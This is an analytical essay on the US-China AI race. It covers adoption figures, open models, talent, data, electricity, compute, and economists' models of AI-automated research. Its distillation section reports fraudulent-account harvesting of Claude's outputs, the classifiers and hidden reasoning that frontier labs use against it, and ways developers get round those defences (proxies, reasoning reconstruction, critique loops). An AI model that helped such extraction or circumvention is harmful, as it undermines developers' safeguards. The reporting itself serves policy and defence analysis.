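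A November 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval summarised in Russian, argues that America leads in adoption. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. In a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, the United States ranked 17th and China was in the bottom half. Cloud computing and business software matter because most companies get AI through software they already use. A company with its records in a modern database can switch on an AI feature, while one that keeps records on paper has years of work to do first.

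After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, news outlets reported that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rushing to adopt its model. Within months, analysts found that much of this adoption was shallow. Many institutions had bought stand-alone machines with the model installed but had not connected them to their other software. Small hospitals often lacked systems to collect the data the model needed, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals have systems that AI can connect to.

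The article also gives reasons to doubt that AI Plus helps. One of the plan's priorities is "global cooperation", and local officials who follow it closely may move money there from health care, where AI has already proved useful. Beijing's preference for state companies and chosen champions can also sustain weak products that customers would otherwise have abandoned. But a target can also push a cautious manager to try something useful. Either way, a government target doesn't measure adoption. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and single examples for the whole picture.

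Surveys of AI use give mixed results, partly because they count different things. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares several, including a McKinsey survey from March 2025. In that survey, 25% of respondents in Greater China and 15% in North America regularly used AI for work, while 31% and 42%, respectively, used it both at work and in private life. The 25% and 15% appear to cover only people who use AI at work and nowhere else, since adding the two groups gives the overall figures of 56% and 57%. The two regions were therefore practically level in the use of AI at work.

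Microsoft instead estimated what share of all working-age people use AI, including those who do no office work. Its November 2025 figures put America well ahead per person, although China has more users in total. CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* counts only running copies of OpenClaw, a free program for building AI assistants that act on their users' behalf. At the height of the OpenClaw craze in March 2026, China had nearly twice as many copies as America, but America had more per person.

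| What the figure counts | Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who use AI at work, March 2025 | McKinsey, in CSIS | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people who use AI, November 2025 | Microsoft, in CSIS | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| The same, as a number of people | CSIS | 150.4 million | 57.9 million |
| Running copies of OpenClaw, mid-March 2026 | SecurityScorecard, in CFR | 85,000 | 48,900 |
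| The same, per million people | Calculated from the row above | about 60 | about 140 |

Ding and his reviewers disagree about whether totals or rates matter more. David Kang argues that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match it as a power. Ding replies that a large population also uses up resources, and that power depends on efficiency as well as size. On Kang's view, China's 150 million users are the important number, while on Ding's, America's higher rate of use counts for more because it suggests that AI has reached further into the economy.

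None of these figures measures effective use, meaning how much work people get done with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a programmer who directs agents all day may both count as users. OpenClaw's later history illustrates the problem. According to Minval, security holes and poor performance soon limited its spread, and small businesses preferred standard products that were easy to install and update. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake and warns that accounts of it tend to exaggerate.

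High use also has little connection with who builds the best models. The Scaffold's *24th place* describes Microsoft's January 2026 ranking, in which the United States came 24th, with 28.3% of working-age Americans using generative AI. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64% and Singapore second with 60.9%, though neither is known for building frontier models.

### American companies on Chinese models

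Chinese developers have spread their models abroad by giving them away. By April 2026, users around the world had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them, according to The Cipher Brief. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and that a growing number of Silicon Valley startups build on Chinese open models. *Corporate shift exposes cracks in US' China tech strategy* (2026), a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Financial Times report that DoorDash and the German manufacturer Siemens also use Chinese models. These companies chose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

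The newspaper presents this as a failure of American containment, since nobody can recall a model once copies of it are on servers around the world. But Airbnb is putting Qwen to economic use in America. When an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on American chips, the developer may earn nothing, while the company gets cheaper customer service. Open weights let a country benefit from a model it didn't build, so a follower that gives its models away strengthens its rival's economy as well as its own.

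The practice gives China influence. Developers who learn to work with Qwen may keep using it, and Alibaba releases its models partly to bring customers to its cloud business. But wide use can finance a lead in models only if the users pay, and so far the practice has brought in little money for more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

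### When a lead in models becomes a lead in income

A country ahead in AI might use it to grow richer and then invest the income in pulling further ahead. Geopolitics of AGI's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models this process mathematically, with a leader and a follower competing in AI capabilities, deployment across the economy and compute. An economic advantage is decisive when the gap keeps widening on its own. The term adapts Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, in which one actor gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

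The model allows three ways for that to happen:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so the leader's capabilities grow faster and faster.
- In a development flywheel, wide deployment produces real-world data that improves the models, which leads to more deployment.
- In a hardware moat, income from AI pays for more chips, which allow better models and more deployment, which bring in more income.

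The author ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted an advantage as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the runs produced a decisive advantage, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. Of those runs, 96% involved AI speeding up its own progress. In 82 of the 4,000 runs, about 2%, deployment and investment alone produced a decisive advantage. Nearly all of these 82 relied on hardware moats, and flywheels by themselves almost never produced a decisive advantage.

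These figures are shares of the assumptions tried, not probabilities, and the author warns against treating them as forecasts. The model also leaves out military power, allies and other countries. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that economic use alone can decide the contest. In the model, using AI and reinvesting the profits rarely leads to dominance, and when it does, it depends on compute.

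That path is also slow. The median time to a decisive advantage was about 14.5 years through accumulation and about 10 years through an intelligence explosion, although some intelligence explosion runs took only three. Over the few years that short timelines allow, a country could gain a lot from using AI well without opening a gap that its rival could never close.

The follower's options depend on the cause of the gap. In one set of runs, the follower tried to slow the leader's progress at the frontier and block its expansion. Even when the leader's income was five times the follower's, this prevented a decisive result in over 90% of the accumulation cases, but in only 12% of the intelligence explosions. Weak measures taken early did better than strong ones taken late. A follower that responds only to visible differences in income may therefore still have time if the leader is ahead in using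 AI, but probably not if the leader's AI is speeding up its own research.

### What wide use needs

Widespread use of AI requires inference compute. Kahl estimates in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, which lets American companies absorb the cost of serving large numbers of customers. China has about four times as many people, so by these figures America has roughly 28 times as much compute per person. If Chinese workers used AI as heavily as American workers, and their models needed as much processing, China would need about four times as much inference compute as America.

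This shortage seems likely to last because Chinese companies are spending much less on AI than American ones. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Four American companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that limited compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for tighter sanctions later.

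Chinese developers have responded by reducing the computing needed for each answer. They use designs that activate only part of a model for each word, cut the memory needed for long documents and store the model's numbers less precisely. Many factory tasks also need only a small specialised model. These methods let China do more with its chips, and they explain how a country can adopt AI widely with little compute, especially in manufacturing. They help least with the long tasks that AI agents perform, which use far more processing than a short chatbot answer.

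Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, access to operational data and willingness to use AI in real work. That is plausible for customer service or reading invoices, where a model from last year may do. Access to the best models matters most for tasks that only the newest ones can finish, because an organisation without them cannot make up the difference by deploying an older model faster. As AI takes on harder work, the standard for "good enough" will rise.

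Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute starts from a view close to Dotterrer's but focuses on hardware. He argues in *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, from Faster, Please!, that Chinese developers will keep reproducing frontier capabilities within months and releasing them to everyone. He therefore wants Washington to watch the supply of memory chips, chip packaging, data centres and electricity, which determine who can serve AI to the world.

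In a 2025 letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the writer Dan Wang argued that winning meant spreading AI through society as well as building good models, and that China might do better once compute was no longer the main bottleneck. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, he still credits China with better organised efforts to bring AI into its economy. But he no longer thinks China has the better long-term position, chiefly because the compute gap keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, which is too long if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

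## Whether talent, ideas, data and electricity cancel out

The claim that compute and effective use decide the lead holds only if the other factors roughly cancel out, because each is about equal on both sides, easy to copy or too slow to change. But when a factor is slow to change, an existing advantage in it lasts. If one country has better researchers now, and its rival cannot train or hire their equals within three years, the difference adds to the lead for the whole race.

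Some methods do not cancel out because they help mainly the follower. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined three ways developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. For each, it asked whether the follower would save much more compute than the leader.

### Talent

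China educates a large share of the world's best AI researchers, and American institutions employ many of them.

| What the figure measures | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 who were still at US institutions | 2025 | 87 of 100 | Qian |
| Chinese-origin share of top US AI researchers | 2025 | 35.7% | Qian |
| DeepSeek's staff compared with Anthropic's | end of 2025 | one twentieth | Qian |
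| Yearly pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | April 2026 | about $350,000 | Epoch AI |
| The same at DeepSeek | April 2026 | $100,000–200,000 | Epoch AI |
| Pay at Chinese developers compared with American ones | autumn 2026 | about one eighth | Qian |
| Top AI researchers who took their first degree in China | December 2026 | more than half | 80,000 Hours |

Both pay comparisons favour America, though by very different amounts, perhaps because Epoch AI counts only junior staff. Headcount seems to matter less, since DeepSeek builds competitive models with a small fraction of Anthropic's staff.

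The 87 researchers who stayed had all reached America by 2019, so the figure is weak evidence about students choosing between the two countries now. Fewer researchers may now be moving to America. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, cites a Stanford report that found the flow of tech experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese researchers out. According to 80,000 Hours, a growing share of researchers who study in China stay there to work.

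In a short race, the people already in place matter more than new arrivals. If researchers keep leaving at the 2019–2025 rate, about six of the remaining 87 will leave in the next three years. A much faster exodus would weaken America and also strengthen its rival, because the researchers who left would often go to work there.

Some of America's advantage in talent comes from its compute. Qian points out that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas because chips are scarce. After Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, a Shanghai investor warned that talent might follow the computing power abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

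Some evidence suggests that talent matters more than compute. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took up. But the respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and frontier developers use more than almost anyone. The survey doesn't show which country has the better researchers.

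America has a modest talent advantage at the frontier that China is unlikely to remove within three years, so talent does not quite cancel out. The AI Futures Project is less sure, because China graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs while America recruits from the whole world. It declines to say which country comes out ahead.

### Ideas

The AI Futures Project argues that nobody keeps a better algorithm secret for long. Researchers learn a good deal about a rival's model by talking to it and reading its papers and documentation. Companies also hire each other's staff and ask them what they know. The project thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could impose tighter security, but many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without phones. The project therefore expects some leaking to continue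 through 2027 and 2028.

Leaks take time, though, which helps the leader. Suppose every American idea reaches China after six months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the newest American methods would be about 1.7 times as efficient as the ones Chinese developers are using. If effective compute at the frontier grows ninefold a year, that efficiency gap would put Chinese developers about three months behind.

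Epoch AI's examples suggest that six months is a reasonable guess for how long others take to reproduce an advance. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Their version scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original, and probably used about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months.

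Epoch AI still doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The leaders copy too, and even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy everything they needed.

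Epoch AI is also sceptical that developers with less compute can innovate faster. Scarcity pushes them to take risks on methods that save compute, because a failure costs much less in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to reduce the memory a model needs and make reinforcement learning cheaper. But OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and Epoch AI thinks companies with more chips and the best-paid researchers will probably continue to make more of the discoveries.

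*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why shared ideas do not bring the follower level with the leader. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Developers who spend the same as before also get a better model (the performance effect).

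Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and efficiency doubles every year. A company that can spend $250 million will reach it in two years. But by then, the company with $1 billion can train a model that would cost $4 billion today. Efficiency gains therefore let more developers match earlier leading models, while the biggest spender stays ahead.

Pilz and colleagues add that when an efficiency gain first makes a new ability possible, usually only the largest investors can use it. A country that wants to be first to develop very capable AI therefore gains little from cheaper training if its rival has it too.

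The model assumes that everyone has equal access to better methods and that spending stays constant, but neither is quite true. The lasting differences in efficiency between developers in the MIT study suggest that some methods stay private, and Pilz and colleagues note that large investors have increased their spending faster than others. Both would widen the gap. The gap can close if extra performance stops being useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and after that a larger budget made almost no difference. Few people think AI research is near such a ceiling.

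On balance, ideas come close to cancelling. A delay worth a few months probably favours America, which produces more of the important ones.

### Data

Qian argues that little of China's data helps to train frontier models, although many people expect the country's large population and its government's access to personal information to give it an advantage. Models first train on an enormous body of text, which American and Chinese developers take mostly from the same internet. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other.

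More of the progress now comes from post-training, the stages in which a model learns to reason, write code and carry out long tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Post-training requires specialised data, such as expert solutions and simulated workplaces where a model can practise. China's industry for producing this data is at a much earlier stage than America's.

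This obstacle looks temporary. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of experts who could write such data, but its developers prefer to copy from models because that is cheaper. ChinaTalk adds that suppliers often sell training datasets to the frontier companies at a premium, then sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower can therefore get much of the same data by waiting.

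General text gives America and China almost no advantage over each other. America leads in specialised data, but Chinese developers could probably close much of that gap within two or three years by hiring people or buying data.

### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and AI data centres need a great deal of it. Qian replies that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of the total. But a data centre needs only the power that a country can spare or add, and China does well by that standard too. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* listed spare grid capacity among the country's strengths in 2025, along with the political will to build data centres quickly.

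Qian's stronger argument is that electricity is useful only to a country with chips to run. Extra power lets China run less efficient chips, but China still needs enough of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when it runs models. On those figures, China would need 25 of the Huawei chips to match one R200, and it can't yet make enough of them.

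A power shortage could still hurt America if its companies bought chips faster than they could power them. This would count as a loss of compute, because the chips would sit idle. The AI Futures Project expects America to find enough power through 2027 and 2028. If so, electricity cancels out in a short race because neither country has chips it cannot power, even though they have very different amounts of electricity.

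### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is often legitimate. The Allen Institute for AI used it to build its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The dispute is about developers who break a rival's rules by collecting its outputs.

Of Epoch AI's three routes, training on a stronger model's answers most clearly helps the follower. A frontier developer has no better model to learn from, so it has to teach its model new skills through reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute. A follower can then train on that model's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying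 American AI*.

Epoch AI's evidence on how much compute this saves is patchy:

- On a single mathematics test, distillation from DeepSeek's R1 into smaller Qwen models matched the effect of more than a hundred times as much pre-training compute. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the gain was several-fold.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included other improvements, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit.
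- OpenAI's smaller models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

Small models distilled from a larger one perform considerably worse than the original. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while a Qwen model distilled from it scored 62% and the smallest distilled model scored 34%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on real work. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower come very close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

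A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 3.3-fold. At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months per doubling, the lead would fall from about 11 months to between five and six. ChinaTalk reports that the institute estimates distillation recovers about 6.5 months, equal to a fourfold increase in compute at that rate. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, but the two are not fully independent because both rely partly on the same experiments with R1.

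| Source of the estimate | Gap now | Gap without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, in Hindustan Times | 3–6 months | almost double |
| DeepSeek insiders, reported by The Information, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 months | about 9 months |
| ChinaTalk, which also counts other ways of following | 6–7 months | 13–14 months |

Some people think these estimates give distillation too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, when the model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers had made real innovations. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

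A better starting point can help a lot, though. OpenAI trained some copies of a model on a stronger model's full reasoning and others on a summary of it. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally did better on tests of hacking skill, and kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

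ByteDance's experience supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation, because it could help them catch up but hardly ever overtake. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain why it is behind.

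### The defences of autumn 2026

Chinese developers had been distilling on a growing scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies over five months. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

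American companies concentrated their defences on their models' reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. These steps are valuable training data because they contain much that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal them, use automated classifiers to spot attempts to extract them, and ban suspicious accounts. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, so even failed attempts cost money.

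Early evidence suggests that Anthropic's new methods reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90–99%, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the methods wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic may still give up 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in internal tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

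These figures describe how much reasoning escapes, which is different from how much Chinese models lose. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, and a 99% cut would leave one billion. About 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, so at the weak end of Anthropic's range a determined developer might still get a useful amount, although copying all of a frontier model's skills takes far more data.

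Reports from Chinese companies suggest that the defences against distillation are working to some extent. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, quotes unnamed insiders who partly blame the defences for delays to Z.ai's next flagship model. They also say the defences have slowed Moonshot, which has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. One company's safeguards are therefore less effective if its rivals' are weak.

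Chinese developers have other ways to learn from American models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk notes that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning protects it least in software engineering, where American models could do most to speed up AI research. When Claude writes code, the code and the tools it uses stay visible, and a developer can check the code by running it. According to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean report on The Information's interviews, Chinese developers also ask American models to criticise their own models' answers, then repeat the process.

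Distillation does not cancel out. It gives the follower several months, perhaps half the lead that compute alone would produce, which makes the remainder in the equation clearly negative. If defences against distillation hold, the remainder will move closer to zero and the claim will become more accurate. But a follower cannot use distillation to take the lead, because it has nothing to copy once it has caught up.

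### Theft

A spy who copied a model's trained parameters would get the whole model at once, without paying to train it. The stolen model might even be unreleased, since American companies keep some in-house for months. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals finished models and algorithmic secrets but never fully closes the gap.

Model theft helps whoever is behind, so it does not cancel either. A single successful theft could erase a seven-month lead at once. The lead would then reopen as the original developer trained its next model, unless the thief could use the stolen one to keep up. Keeping up becomes more likely as models become able to do AI research, but running many copies takes chips, and China would still have fewer of them. Companies can improve their security within a couple of years, so how much theft matters depends on what they do.

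### State direction

Governments can change the race faster than universities or power grids can. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule, effective three days later, that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress estimates that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. American officials can therefore try to restrict almost half of China's supply.

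China's government can direct companies to pool their chips, as the AI Futures Project imagines, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a stronger push towards very capable AI in the country's latest Five-Year Plan. State direction can also do harm. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which America has approved for sale, to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. That may help China in ten years, but it leaves Chinese developers with less compute now.

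State direction clearly differs between the countries, but most of its effect comes through compute, so a correct count of each country's chips, and of how many go to its leading project, already includes that part. The rest comes through immigration rules, security and measures against distillation.

### If very capable AI takes longer

Over ten years, more of these factors favour China. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which the country accepts a lag in models for about a decade while it learns to make its own advanced chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that China could produce such chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls as loosely as it has so far, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped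 in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

If China had enough good chips, the number of data centres it could run would depend on power, so its electricity supply would become an advantage. Its advantage in graduates would also have time to matter, particularly if fewer researchers move to America each year. The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI began to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s.

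A long race would give American companies more time as well. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their rivals can. It considers the gains noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects them to grow within a few years. These gains could widen America's lead before Chinese chips are good enough to close it, even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

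## How compute and AI labour combine in AI research

AI research may not fit the equation for the lead, which multiplies compute by effective use. A team whose chips are already busy gains little from more ideas. How far effective use of AI in research can make up for a shortage of compute depends on how easily AI labour, the work that copies of a model do, can replace experiments.

### The production function and sigma

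Economists approach questions like this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Several studies of AI research use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Sigma (σ), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.

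When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input caps output. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute, like extra drivers for a fixed number of taxis. At σ = 1, the formula becomes a product, K^γ × L^(1−γ), the kind of multiplication used in the equation for the lead.

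The table shows how research effort grows when a developer adds AI labour but no compute. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of a little over two, and with a thousand times, by a factor of more than 100. The value of σ therefore matters most once a developer can run very many AI researchers.

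### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024 computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily swap one for the other should have moved heavily into compute. Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 27 observations in all, and fitted this equation, with an allowance for lasting differences between the companies:

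ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

They found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

That calculation treats a unit of research compute as equally useful in every year. But as AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, in which labour combines with near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute, so it stays the same if both grow tenfold.

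The second model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The two models' results differ so much because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell, and the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if nothing else could replace the experiments.

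The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments that year as on final training runs. The error would not change σ if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the ratio varied. Variation would affect the second model more, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

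The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. One sign that small experiments can be enough is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. On the other hand, it is hard to see how anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which could barely stay coherent.

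Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, partly because this keeps the model simple. On that assumption, adding AI labour does not speed up research.

Under the near-frontier model of AI research, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would improve its algorithms about as fast as the leader. It could train models a tenth of the size and run as many experiments near that size as the leader runs near its own, though its models would still be smaller.

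### How much labour alone could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, which implies that compute and labour are mild complements. In the formula with equal weights, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.96. The matching σ would be somewhat lower because the new researchers are also better than the old ones.

The same figure weakens the project's argument that a larger Chinese talent pool would hardly matter. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so a 25-fold gain is roughly 1.4 times per doubling, and four times the talent would nearly double research speed. Some of the 25-fold gain comes from quality rather than numbers, which lowers the estimate. But labour and compute are complements, so early doublings bring larger gains than late ones, which raises it. Doubling research speed would matter a good deal if,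 as the project forecasts, the leading American project had only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a Chinese national one.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the formula to an endless supply of superhuman researchers. With a σ of 0.83, they could never make research more than about 30 times faster than now on the same chips. Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of only about six times the current speed. Estimates of σ from across the economy imply ceilings from 2 to about 100 times.

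Davidson doubts that such estimates of σ carry over to AI research. They mostly come from industries where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster, and ability matters more in research than in factory work. Economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days.

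Davidson's most important objection is that the same chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. One could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these need as much compute as before because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

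This is a good reply to the view that σ is close to zero. It is weaker against a σ of 0.6 or 0.8, because the number of researchers also rose steeply over those years and could have hidden part of the shortage.

A reader's reply to Davidson raises a problem for every ceiling of this kind. The formula gives a ceiling relative to the present, so the result depends on whether labour or compute is already scarce. Suppose an AI company had all its current chips but only one slow researcher. At the σ used by Epoch AI, the formula implies that adding billions of brilliant researchers would never make the company more than about six times faster, although real companies are already much faster than that one researcher. It also implies that modern chips would hardly help a company whose only computer was an abacus.

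Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so the 30-fold ceiling is near the bottom of what he expects. He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. That threshold seems too high for a race, since the two ends of the range already give results that differ threefold at a thousand times the labour.

### The slow corporations

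In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question with a thought experiment rather than a formula, comparing three imaginary companies that have the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
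| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | A normal mix | Like the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

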